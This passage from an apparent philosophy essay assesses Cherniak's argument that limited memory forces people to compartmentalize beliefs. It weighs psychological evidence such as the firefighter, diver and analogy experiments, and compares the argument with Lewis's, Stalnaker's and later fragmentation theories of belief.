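The word "man" in that list matters because people partly organize their own memories through their habits, and Millgram allows that a person may choose which habits to acquire. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, built a theory of agents around such choices. An agent can reason about its own limits and then adopt "laws of thought", rules that govern what it does automatically from then on. A pilot who decides always to use a checklist is doing this. To that extent she has designed her own thinking, and we can call her rational for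 it even when the checklist misses something. Millgram seems to be right that a lapse resulting from the organization people inherit may be excusable but does them no credit.

Compartments are also a reason to doubt that ideal rationality is a harmless simplification that can be corrected later, the way a physicist adds friction to a model. An ideal agent with unlimited speed would gain nothing by dividing its memory and would lose some connections, so a single store is best for it. Adding a little random error to this agent would not produce Smith, because people's lapses tend to follow the boundaries between compartments.

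Imitating the ideal agent would also slow down memory searches. If a person with a million items in 1,000 groups merged them all, her searches would take 500 times as long.

### The belief that some of one's beliefs are false

In the preface paradox, accepting an inconsistency seems sensible. Lehrer held that the careful author should not believe that at least one of her 300 statements is false. Cherniak disagreed, because a belief set as large as a person's is almost certainly inconsistent already.

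The larger a set of statements, the more likely it is to contain a false one. Suppose the author is 99 per cent sure of each statement and the statements are independent. With two statements, the chance that at least one is false is about 2 per cent. It passes one-half at 69 statements, and for the whole book it is about 95 per cent.

Lehrer's advice protects her from very little. If she takes it, she gives up a belief that is 95 per cent likely to be true. Keeping the belief would make her certain to be wrong about something, but she already has a 95 per cent chance of that without it. The expected number of her false beliefs would rise only from 3 to about 3.05 if she kept it.

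None of this depends on compartments. The figures would be the same for an author with perfect recall and no hidden contradictions, as long as she could be wrong about the facts. The paradox therefore supports Cherniak's model of memory less than he suggests. His separate claim that an author's beliefs are probably already inconsistent does draw on the model, but the advice doesn't depend on that claim.

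Limited memory explains why this inconsistency is harmless. To derive a contradiction, the author would have to use all 300 statements and the extra belief together, but she can think about only a few at once. An inconsistency between two of her statements would be much more dangerous, since she might rely on both in the same argument.

One could still say that her beliefs are defective and that we merely forgive her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view from the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who hold that "some standards are met only by going beyond normal human limits". One of their examples is a person whose evidence supports a conclusion beyond her normal powers to accept. For instance, a mother might be unable to bring herself to weigh the evidence that her son committed a crime. The evidence still supports his guilt, and it seems that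 she ought to believe he is guilty.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a belief stops being faulty when its owner can't help having it, but Cherniak doesn't need to think so. He can agree that a set of beliefs containing a hidden conflict is worse than the same set without it, and ask only whether the person should spend her time looking for the conflict. The mother's case also differs from the author's, because if the mother could face the evidence, she would have a better belief and lose nothing. The author could become consistent only by dropping a statement she has excellent reason to accept or by denying that she makes mistakes, and either would make her beliefs less reasonable. So removing an inconsistency is not always an improvement, even if inconsistency is always some kind of fault.

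### The best use of limited resources

Cherniak argues only that a memory like ours needs some division. Some psychologists have since looked for the way of thinking that makes the best use of a limited mind. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) start with the operations a brain can perform and the time and effort each takes. From all the methods such a brain could use, they then pick the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the time and effort it is expected to take.

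Applied to memory, this gives a reason to prefer one size of compartment to another. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million items, a person misses 5 per cent of the connections she needs with 100 groups and 10 per cent with 1,000 (these rates are invented). A search takes 10,100 steps with 100 groups and 2,000 with 1,000. If a missed connection does as much harm as 50,000 wasted steps, the average total is 12,600 for 100 groups and 7,000 for 1,000, so the smaller groups are better. If the harm equals a million wasted steps, the totals are 60,100 and 102,000, so the larger groups are better.

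The best arrangement thus depends on how harmful mistakes are, which Cherniak's argument does not consider. The person might also do better to search widely when a mistake could kill her and narrowly otherwise.

Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution, development and learning usually find the method in advance and the person then uses it, so they do not suppose that anyone performs such calculations before thinking. This fits Millgram's distinction between the designer and the device. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a way of building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. They also expect people to fall short of the best method, because the processes that adapt us are limited too and have incomplete information. Rich and colleagues' proofs that good rules of thumb can be hard to find give another reason to expect this.

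When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising its assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and trying again. But someone who kept adding limits until the model matched people's behaviour could make any behaviour look like the best use of a sufficiently limited mind, which is Millgram's slope again. To guard against this, Lieder and Griffiths recommend basing the limits on independent evidence and stopping after a reasonable attempt, even if people still do worse than the model.

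The safeguard sometimes works, because people can fall short of the standard even after it allows for their limits. In experiments where people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, researchers have calculated the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, and people typically gather too much information before they decide.

Nobody can yet calculate the best size for a human compartment in this way, because the answer depends on how the brain searches. The invented examples assume that a person reads labels one at a time. If a cue acts on the whole store at once, as in Hopfield's network, the number of groups has almost no effect on search time. The best division would then depend on something other than speed, and a compartment might hold items from different subjects.

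## Evidence that human knowledge is divided

Experiments can help show whether people's memories are divided by subject. If they are, people should often fail to connect two things they know that they learned under different subjects, and they should do much better when reminded of both.

The same failures could occur simply because people recall whatever their present situation reminds them of. A woman might then remember a fact in the room where she learned it but not elsewhere, whatever the fact is about. Smith's lapse fits either explanation. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to vary either the subject matter or the situation while holding the other constant, and most of the classic experiments did not do this.

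### Asking people to state their beliefs

In 1960 McGuire asked people to rate how likely each statement in a questionnaire was to be true. The statements included sets of three that formed an argument. In one set, the first statement was that the city would ban any recreation that seriously endangered health, the second that pollution was making swimming at the local beaches a serious danger to health, and the third that the city would ban swimming there. A week later the same people filled in the questionnaire again.

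Ratings like these can conflict. Suppose someone rates each of the first two statements 90 per cent likely. Each then has a 10 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 per cent. If both are true, the third must be true, so she should rate it at least 80 per cent likely. If she rates it 50 per cent likely, she has made a mistake somewhere.

When people rated their beliefs a second time, their ratings were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out any conflicts. McGuire called this the "Socratic effect", after Socrates' habit of questioning people about their opinions. He thought that questioning brings beliefs into an "arena of consciousness", where people can compare them. Cherniak identified this arena with short-term memory.

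The effect supports Cherniak's view that people mostly check their beliefs against one another while those beliefs are active. It is poor evidence that knowledge is divided by subject, because the statements about the beaches all concern one subject and people's ratings of them still conflicted. Almost any inconsistency would count as a conflict between subjects if subjects were so narrow that people filed the first statement under city government and the second under pollution.

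Stating some beliefs also seems to bring related ones to mind. According to *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions*, people who had rated some of the statements in an argument were much more likely to think, wrongly, that the questionnaire had contained another statement from the same argument. Having seen the concepts in the missing statement was not enough to explain the mistake, and it didn't matter whether that statement was a premise or the conclusion. This suggests that memory links some beliefs by their logical connections, which would help a person recall premises together when she needs them.

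A person's beliefs can become more consistent without her correcting an error. Simon and Holyoak (2002) place McGuire's work among theories of the 1940s and 1950s about how people keep their attitudes consistent, such as Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. They also describe "coherence shifts", in which people turn ambiguous evidence into a coherent decision. A person who does this may end up with beliefs that agree because she changed one to fit another.

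### Carrying a solution from one story to another

Cherniak thought Karl Duncker's experiments on problem-solving showed the same kind of lapse as Smith's. In Duncker's radiation problem, a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength is high only where they meet.

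Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, ran five experiments in which people read a military story before attempting a medical problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. He sends small groups down many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. People tended to find the matching solution to the medical problem, provided the experimenters hinted that they should use the story.

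The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* reports that 10 per cent of people solved the problem without help, 30 per cent after reading the story, and between 75 and 92 per cent after reading the story and getting the hint. Since a tenth would have solved it anyway, the story alone helped about a fifth of the readers. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and got an even clearer result. Without the hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

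Cherniak's argument predicts this pattern. The hint didn't explain the solution, so most people who needed it must already have had the necessary information in memory. They had read the story shortly before, so they probably hadn't forgotten it. Bauernschmidt compares the task with remembering to do something planned, such as posting a letter. In both cases, a person has to recall something at the right moment without anyone asking for it.

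But the army and tumour problems differ in appearance as well as subject. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, computer programming and word processing often use earlier examples as guides to new problems. Without prompting, people do this much less often when the problems come from different fields and also look unlike each other. A memory with no divisions would fail in the same cases if it retrieved whatever resembled the present question.

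In 1987 Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh came closer to separating the effect of resemblance from that of subject. In their story, the filament of an expensive light bulb is mended with several weak laser beams because one strong beam would shatter the glass. Repairing a bulb and treating a tumour are different subjects, but both involve rays. Most people who read this story used its solution on the radiation problem without a hint, and far fewer did so when ultrasound replaced the lasers. This favours resemblance over a boundary between subjects as the explanation, though a defender of compartments could say that people file the laser story and the radiation problem together under "rays".

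Setting also matters. In another experiment, psychologists left six minutes between the stories and the radiation problem. People who stayed in the same context made some use of the stories, while people whose context had changed made none. The failure to apply a solution from one subject to another is therefore good evidence that people miss connections they are able to make, but setting and the degree of resemblance between the stories and the problem could explain much of it even if knowledge isn't divided by subject.

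### Firefighters who contradicted themselves

Better evidence that knowledge is divided comes from experts. Fires tend to spread uphill and in the direction of the wind. When a light wind blows downhill, the slope may matter more and the fire may climb against the wind, but a stronger wind can drive it downhill.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict how bush fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope worked against each other. In a second experiment, some problems described a fire to be controlled and others a back-burn, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. The physics is the same in both cases, yet the experts expected an identical fire to go uphill if it was a back-burn and downhill if it was a fire to be controlled. The novices' predictions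 did not depend on the kind of fire.

The experts' habits made sense in their work. Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters most, but most fires they have to control occur in strong winds. An expert who uses one rule for each kind of fire is usually right and saves some thought. She goes wrong only when the wind is unusual for that kind of fire, so this is a real example of what Cherniak called local irrationality.

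However, the experts seem to have grouped their knowledge by the occasions on which they use it, not by subject. Both rules are about how fire spreads, so a memory arranged by subject would presumably keep them together. Grouping by occasion fits Cherniak's definition of compartments, which concerns only what people recall together, but it means that a person's compartments may not match a library's subject headings.

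Experiments with volunteers make it less likely that the experts were only treating the word "back-burn" as evidence about something the problem left out. In one, psychologists taught people how wind affects the speed of a fire on a slope. As a downhill wind strengthens, it first slows a fire that is climbing, then turns it round and makes it spread faster, so a graph of speed against wind is U-shaped. Most examples from the falling half of the graph were labelled "back-burn", and most from the rising half were labelled "to be controlled". When the volunteers then predicted the speed for new winds, their answers under each label closely resembled those of people who had learned only the matching half of the graph.

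Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, found the same thing with a cue that had no meaning. Volunteers learned to sort figures, such as rectangles containing a vertical bar, into two categories. A figure's colour didn't reveal its category, but it indicated which of two partial rules would sort the figure correctly. Many volunteers came to use one rule for each colour, and put the same figure in different categories when its colour changed. Four earlier experiments, in *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization*, had a similar result, though again only some volunteers divided their knowledge.

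The difficulty of searching a large memory can't explain why these volunteers divided their knowledge, since they had only just learned a single task. A more likely reason is that two simple rules are easier to learn than one complicated rule. *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), which presents a model of how people learn such relationships, assumes that people split their knowledge whenever a task is complex. In later experiments with several kinds of figure, the split disappeared only when people learned the task quickly and became very good at it. People do have separate bodies of knowledge that can contradict one another, but these experiments support a different explanation from Cherniak's.

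If people go wrong because they consider only one of the relevant facts, showing them both should help. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues, in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, report that visual aids help people form a more integrated picture of how fires behave, and they propose a display that makes the key variables stand out. Such a display would prompt firefighters to consider the relevant facts together, as the friend's question might have prompted Smith to do.

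### Words learned underwater

Many textbooks illustrate the power of context with a study of divers. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, analysed results from sixteen members of university diving clubs, most of whom they tested in open water near Oban in Scotland. The divers heard a list of 36 unrelated words twice, either on the shore or about six metres underwater. They copied out some digits to clear the words from short-term memory, and four minutes after that they wrote down as many words as they could remember. Each diver did this in all four combinations of places, on different days. The average number of words they recalled was as follows:

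| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

The divers remembered nearly 50% more words when they recalled them where they had learned them. In a second experiment, Godden and Baddeley tested whether the disturbance of changing places could explain this. Sixteen divers learned and recalled words on land twice, once with a swim and a dive in between. They remembered 8.7 words with the dive and 8.4 without it, so the disturbance did not seem to matter.

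Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the study with sixteen divers in a heated pool and found that they did not recall words better in the place where they had learned them. Words learned on land were easier to remember in both places. The divers recalled words learned underwater better on land than underwater, the opposite of the original result.

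The two studies differed in several ways. Murre's pool was warm and less than two metres deep, so being underwater there was probably less unlike being on land than it was off the Scottish coast. His divers did all four tests in about an hour and a half, and words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. They also changed places and came back even when they learned and recalled in the same place, and a television crew was filming them. After another researcher reanalysed the data, Murre (2022) accepted in an addendum that he should have allowed for each diver taking part in all four conditions. With this correction, the combination of places had a statistically significant effect, but the pattern was still not the expected one. FORRT's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Murre's study as the only replication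 attempt and classes it as failed.

Neither study had enough divers to settle the matter. Murre estimates that the effect in the original study, measured as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was at least 2.7, while experiments on context and recall usually find about 0.25. An experimenter who tested everyone in both conditions would need about 125 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. Changing someone's surroundings probably makes recall slightly worse, but the original figures are almost certainly too high.

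Even a large effect would have supported only cueing by context, not division by subject, because Godden and Baddeley chose their words at random. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) had people study items in a virtual underwater world or on a virtual Mars, each of which came with its own body of knowledge. People recalled items better in the world where they had studied them, and the advantage was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world. Shin and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on fitting an item into the body of knowledge a person is using. If so, a place helps recall partly by bringing a subject to mind, which is closer to Cherniak's picture than the diving study is.

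### When knowing more slows recall

Anderson's experiments with sentences such as "the hippie is in the park" bear on whether grouping by subject speeds recall. In 1974 he reported that people took about 1.1 seconds to recognize a sentence when they had learned one fact about the person and one about the place. With three facts about each, they took about a quarter of a second longer. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because the facts fan out from a single concept. The effect fits the theory of spreading activation if each concept has a limited amount of activation to divide among its links.

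The fan effect alone supports neither division by subject nor cueing by context. If anything, it poses a difficulty for the idea that people group beliefs by subject, because the more beliefs a person stores under one subject, the longer she should take to find any one of them. An expert on Napoleon would then be slower than a schoolchild to confirm that he lost at Waterloo.

In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr found an exception to the effect. Learning more facts didn't slow people down when the facts fitted together. If people learn that Marty broke the bottle and that Marty didn't delay the trip, the facts seem unrelated. If they also learn that Marty was chosen to christen a ship, all three fit one familiar event.

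Lynne Reder and Anderson showed in 1980 that a shared theme only partly removes the fan effect. In the earlier tests, the false sentences did not fit the theme, so people could answer by judging whether a sentence sounded like something from a ship launching. When Reder and Anderson used false sentences that did fit the theme, people had to find the exact fact, and the fan effect came back.

Grouping beliefs by subject helps with some questions, since a person can sometimes answer from the theme without finding a particular belief. It doesn't make a particular belief any faster to find within its group. Smith needed one specific belief, that flames ignite petrol, and a general sense of what goes with petrol tanks might not have been enough.

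### Are there really two memory stores?

Cherniak took his figure of about six items for short-term memory from George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". In 2001, Nelson Cowan proposed a figure of about four for when experimenters prevent people from rehearsing or combining items, and many psychologists now give a range of three to five. Others doubt that there is a fixed number. They think people divide a limited resource among the items, so each extra item makes them remember all the items less precisely.

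Cherniak's argument is stronger if short-term memory holds four beliefs rather than six, because recalling the right beliefs then matters even more than he thought. Six beliefs make fifteen pairs and twenty groups of three, but four make only six pairs and four groups of three. An agent with random recall would therefore wait two and a half times as long for a particular pair to come up together.

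The capacity limit applies to chunks, and a chunk can be large. Someone who knows no history sees twelve separate digits in 106617891945, while a historian sees three dates. Expertise lets people pack more into short-term memory, so an expert may be able to compare beliefs that a beginner couldn't hold in mind together. This is another advantage of organizing knowledge by subject, separate from faster search.

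Long-term memory is also less inert than Cherniak's model implies. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt asked people to decide whether two strings of letters were both words. People were about 85 milliseconds faster for related words, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones. Thinking of one word seems to make related words easier to retrieve, even when they haven't come to mind. Partly for this reason, Cowan treats short-term memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active, with a few items at the centre of attention and others partly active.

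Stored memories may even interact during sleep. In 2004, Ullrich Wagner, Jan Born and colleagues reported teaching volunteers a number task with a hidden shortcut. Eight hours later, 59 per cent of those who had slept discovered the shortcut, compared with 23 per cent of those who had stayed awake. Later experiments on sleep and problem-solving have had mixed results. If the effect is real, people can sometimes prepare a connection without thinking about it, and their beliefs would be less divided than Cherniak supposed. But finding a shortcut in one task is very different from noticing that two beliefs about different things conflict, and Cherniak had already allowed for a little processing in long-term memory.

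## How the argument bears on theories of fragmented belief

The firefighters seem to have contradictory beliefs, since they expected a back-burn to climb a slope and an identical fire to run down it. On Cherniak's account, each of them has one large set of beliefs and recalls different parts of it on different occasions. Other philosophers hold a view called fragmentation, on which a person can have several separate bodies of belief, each guiding her in different situations. On this view, Smith's belief that flames ignite petrol is in the body of belief that guides him when he lights a bonfire, but not in the one that guides him at the tank.

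Both accounts can fit everything Smith does. It is less clear whether Cherniak's case for compartments is also a case for fragmentation.

### Lewis's street and Stalnaker's possible worlds

The best-known example of fragmented belief comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who described his own beliefs about Princeton in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railroad ran north–south, and that the two were parallel, each to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the street and the railroad are at least 50 degrees apart, so the three can't all be true.

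In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines how such a person would behave. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way north is, he points across the street. If someone asks him on the train, he points along the track. Lewis explained his own mistake by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railroad's direction, and both included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railroad both ran northeast–southwest.

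Lewis wanted to protect classical logic, in which a contradiction implies everything. Some logicians had proposed weaker rules, partly so that a person with contradictory beliefs would not be committed to every statement. Lewis thought weaker rules unnecessary, because people avoid this problem by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. He counted a statement among his beliefs if it was true according to any one fragment. He therefore believed each of the three statements about Princeton but not their conjunction.

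In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to solve a different problem. He represented a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that she has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in all of them, so she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. If she believes "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining", the dam breaks in every world in the set, so she believes that it will break.

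Stalnaker's solution was to let people have several belief states at once. In the dam example there are four kinds of world, one for each row of the truth table. Suppose that in one state a person believes that the dam will break if it rains, which rules out only the worlds with rain and an unbroken dam. In another state she believes that it is raining, which rules out the two kinds of world without rain. Each state still allows worlds in which the dam holds, so she doesn't believe in either state that it will break. If she combines the two states, only the worlds with rain and a broken dam remain.

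The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern formalized this idea in 1988 with a logic of local reasoning. Their agent has several sets of possible worlds, one for each frame of mind, and believes a statement if it is true throughout at least one set. The agent can therefore believe both premises about the dam without believing the conclusion. It can also believe a statement in one frame of mind and its denial in another without believing the two together. Fagin and Halpern say that the agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds its sets have in common, which is what it would believe if it combined its frames of mind. The woman in the dam example implicitly believes that the dam will break.

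Within one frame of mind, however, the agent still believes every consequence of its beliefs there, even consequences that are hard to work out. The philosopher Schwarz, discussing fragmentation on his blog, gives the example of a poor chess player who chooses the worse of two moves. The player took both the rules and the position of the pieces into account, so he did combine the relevant beliefs. It is also a necessary truth that one move is better than another in a given position, which means that it holds in every possible world and every belief state already includes it. For mathematics, Stalnaker therefore needed a second explanation, on which people learn that certain sentences express truths.

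Because Cherniak treats beliefs as sentences, he avoids this difficulty. Jones can have "*a* = *b*" and "*b* = *c*" in his belief set without having "*a* = *c*", even though mathematical equations are true in all possible worlds if they are true at all. Cherniak can explain the chess player's mistake by the difficulty of the inference, without supposing any division in his memory. His compartments therefore have less to explain than Stalnaker's belief states do. The three accounts differ on four points:

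| | Cherniak | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are beliefs? | Sentences | Sentences true according to a fragment, though elsewhere he uses sets of possible worlds | Sets of possible worlds |
| How many bodies of belief does a person have? | One, with uneven access, except in extreme cases | Several, which may overlap | Often several |
| What does the division explain? | How people find useful beliefs in time, and why they miss connections | How people live with contradictory beliefs | Why people don't believe everything their beliefs imply |
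| Does division come in degrees? | Yes, in the number of compartments and in their permeability | Only in the number of fragments and how much they overlap | Only in the number of belief states |

### From limited access to separate beliefs

A compartment may hold thousands of beliefs, but a person can think about only a few at a time, so some may conflict without her noticing. Lewis, by contrast, was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from its contents, in which case a fragment with a hidden contradiction would contain every statement. The closest thing to such a fragment in Cherniak's theory is the handful of beliefs in short-term memory, and even there a person may miss a difficult inference.

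Egan uses "fragmented" more broadly, for any model that does not treat all of a person's beliefs as "always on". In one of his examples, the power failed during a thunderstorm and the television went dark, so a friend of his went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but did not apply this knowledge when deciding what to do. Cherniak's model is fragmented in Egan's sense, and would be even if long-term memory had no compartments, because most beliefs in it are inactive at any moment.

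Lewis and Stalnaker made the stronger claim that a person has several bodies of belief. Cherniak's argument doesn't establish this by itself. If it works, it shows that a person can't recall all her beliefs at once and tends to recall some of them together. She might still have one set of beliefs, just as a library with several reading rooms has one collection.

The step from limited recall to several bodies of belief requires a further premise, that pieces of information belong to the same body of belief only if the person can readily use them together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) accept a version of this premise in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, where they hold that patterns of access at least partly determine whether a person has one store of information or two. So they see no important difference between having two stores but being able to use only one at a time, and having one store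 but being able to reach only half of it. Lewis relies on something similar when he divides his beliefs according to the situations in which they guided him.

Cherniak does not accept the premise in general. Jones can't bring his two equations together, but Cherniak says Jones "still believes both of them". Cherniak speaks of separate belief sets only in the extreme case of a split personality.

In this premise, a defender of fragmentation must use "a body of belief" to mean the information that a person can readily use in some recurring kind of situation. If it meant whatever she has in mind at one moment, she would have far too many bodies of belief, since someone with two million memories who thinks of six at a time has about 9 × 10³⁴ possible combinations. Even under the first definition, the number will be manageable only if the same beliefs keep coming to mind together.

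So the case for fragmentation relies on the weakest step in Cherniak's argument, the step from selective recall to groups of beliefs. A memory in which each belief could be reached by many routes could be selective without having stable groups, and a person with such a memory would not have a small set of fragments. Even if the step to groups is sound, the case also needs the premise about access.

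If a person has several bodies of belief, there is still the question of what she believes overall. Lewis and Stalnaker would say that she believes whatever at least one of them contains. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, call this suggestion tempting but reject it because they think the relation between access and belief is too messy for a simple rule. To decide whether she has a particular belief, they prefer to ask whether the information available to her in various situations predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone with that belief.

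By this test Smith believes that flames ignite petrol, as Cherniak also concludes. He uses matches to light bonfires, and one lapse at a petrol tank doesn't outweigh the rest of his behaviour. A philosopher can therefore hold that Smith's access to the belief varies between situations without concluding that the belief itself comes and goes.

### Later arguments from limited resources

Elga and Rayo's paper is also a chapter of *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), a collection edited by Cristina Borgoni, Dirk Kindermann and Andrea Onofri that includes the chapters by Egan and by Bendaña and Mandelbaum. Their argument starts from telephone directories. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number. These contained the same information as ordinary phone books, but a hacker could use one to find the owner of a number at once, without having to read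 through every entry.

Elga and Rayo point out that setting up a computer database to answer one kind of question quickly often makes other questions slower to answer. In the abstract of the published chapter, *Fragmentation and Information Access*, they describe such uneven access as unavoidable for finite agents. This is close to Cherniak's argument, since in both cases being fast on some questions makes an agent slow or unreliable on others.

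Work on fragmented belief includes examples of a recall failure that Cherniak's compartments do not capture. In one, Jack knows that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. He can give the apartment number when he hears her name, but he can't remember who lives in 23-H when asked. Cherniak defines compartments by which pairs of beliefs a person tends to recall together, whereas Jack's trouble involves only one belief, which he recalls in response to one question but not the other.

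Elga and Rayo represent a person with fragmented beliefs using an "access table", which lists kinds of situation and the information available to her in each. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat, beardless face. Calling her confused about the criminal's appearance would not distinguish her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes a bearded one. An access table does distinguish them, because it records which information each witness uses for which task.

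Elga and Rayo don't try to explain why a person's table is the way it is. They want to use the same kind of table for creatures whose minds work very differently. Cherniak's theory could supply part of the explanation for human beings. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which concerns how a person processes her representations. That approach might suit Jack better, since he may have only one record of where his neighbour lives, which he can read more easily in one direction.

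In a companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga describe how a person's fragments could come together. As her attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her, and she can choose what to attend to next by comparing the expected benefits. They conclude that rationality requires ordinary people to be logically competent and often to think in ways that unify their beliefs, but not to know every logical truth. This resembles Cherniak's standard of making the inferences that are feasible and seem useful. Their account also seems to raise Hume's problem again, because judging what is worth attending to takes information that may itself be unavailable, and at some point she will have to rely on habit.

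Egan gave a different reason for fragmentation in an earlier paper, *Seeing and Believing* (2008). He argued that fragmented beliefs can be better even without a shortage of processing power, if one's senses are fallible and produce beliefs immediately. For example, a woman might see someone across the street who looks like her brother, whom she believes to be in Australia. If all her beliefs adjusted at once, she would have to conclude that he had come home without telling her, and perhaps that he had lost his job. If the new belief at first affects only what she does on the street, she may wave at a stranger, but she won't form these other false beliefs about her brother.

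An agent could therefore have reason to divide its beliefs even if it could search them all instantly. But an agent that waited before believing what it saw would not need the protection this division gives, so Egan's argument depends on how an agent forms beliefs, as Cherniak's does on how it finds them.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue mainly from psychological experiments rather than from the difficulty of searching memory. In one experiment they discuss, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth message, the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, but the next message withdrew this. Ninety per cent of the people who read the correction still referred to the paint or the gas when answering questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Yet more than 90 per cent of them remembered the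 correction when asked about it.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people stored the original report and the correction in separate fragments, and that the question determined which fragment they used. But a single memory could produce the same result, because a question about why a fire spread quickly is more likely to bring paint to mind than a correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say they have no idea how to tell poor search from separate storage. The experiment therefore supports fragmentation mainly for readers who already accept their premise about access.

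Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose that people organize fragments mostly by the place where they learned something. A person who learns a new word in a café would store it in a fragment for the café and recall it faster when reminded of the place. This claim is much more definite than Cherniak's view that people group beliefs by subject. It also seems too strong, because changes of surroundings usually have only a small effect on recall. Bendaña and Mandelbaum do accept that people can copy important information into a fragment about its subject, and the more often people do this, the closer the two proposals become.

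Bendaña and Mandelbaum credit Cherniak with a fragmented model of the mind, though the model has few details about how it works. They describe their own chapter as a possible extension of its descriptive side. Elga and Rayo do not cite him. Greco (2019), in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, lists Lewis, Stalnaker, Egan and several others as defenders of fragmentation, but not Cherniak. Leaving him out makes sense if fragmentation requires several bodies of belief, but it has kept two discussions of the same lapses separate. *Synthese* received Cherniak's paper on memory in November 1980, before Lewis published his example.

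More recently, *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025) argues that one can keep the core of the idea that beliefs should be consistent while giving up the idea that they form a single, unified body. The careful author's 301 beliefs can be divided into consistent fragments. One could contain her 300 statements, and another could contain 299 of them and the belief that she has made a mistake somewhere.

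It is less obvious why her beliefs would be divided in this way. She can think about her fallibility and any one of her statements at the same time, and the paradox doesn't require her to have forgotten anything. Cherniak's answer, that she can reasonably keep a single inconsistent set of beliefs, seems simpler here.

### Norby's objection

Norby (2014) makes the strongest criticism of fragmentation in *Against fragmentation*. He doubts that fragments do more than redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. His example is a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did.

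Norby first asks what a fragment could be in psychological terms. Whether someone recalls a memory depends on how recently and how often she has recalled it, and on whether something in the situation prompts it. These factors can differ for two memories in the same memory system. For example, a picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders. Suppose she believes that octopuses have eight legs and are not arachnids, and also that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. She might never notice the conflict, although all three beliefs are about animals and may be stored in the same system. The boundary between her fragments would then not match any division that psychologists recognize.

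A defender could reply that fragments are only a useful way of modelling people. We could then say that if you believe something, you will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that on this approach an "active" fragment is just one that is guiding your behaviour, so the generalization means only that you will act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true. Psychologists could make the generalization informative by discovering when particular beliefs become active. But Norby says we could then predict behaviour from their discoveries alone and would no longer need fragments.

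Elga and Rayo cite Norby and respond to the worry that an access table might merely list what a person does. They require each row to cover a broad enough kind of situation for the table to reveal a pattern. The witness's table meets this condition because it predicts her choices in any number of new line-ups. This answers the worry, but Elga and Rayo do not try to explain why she has these patterns.

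Cherniak has a better answer to the charge of triviality, because he defines an active belief as one in short-term memory, whether or not it guides what the person does. The claim that people usually act on their active beliefs is then informative and could have turned out false. Norby notes that people sometimes fail to use knowledge that psychologists would call activated. Cherniak can accept this, since he holds active beliefs to a stricter standard than inactive ones but does not require perfection.

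Cherniak's compartments also avoid the problem about octopuses and spiders, because they depend only on patterns of recall and need not match the divisions that psychologists draw. Norby's point that one belief can bring another to mind but not the reverse still causes some difficulty, because a definition based on what people recall together does not capture the direction of the association.

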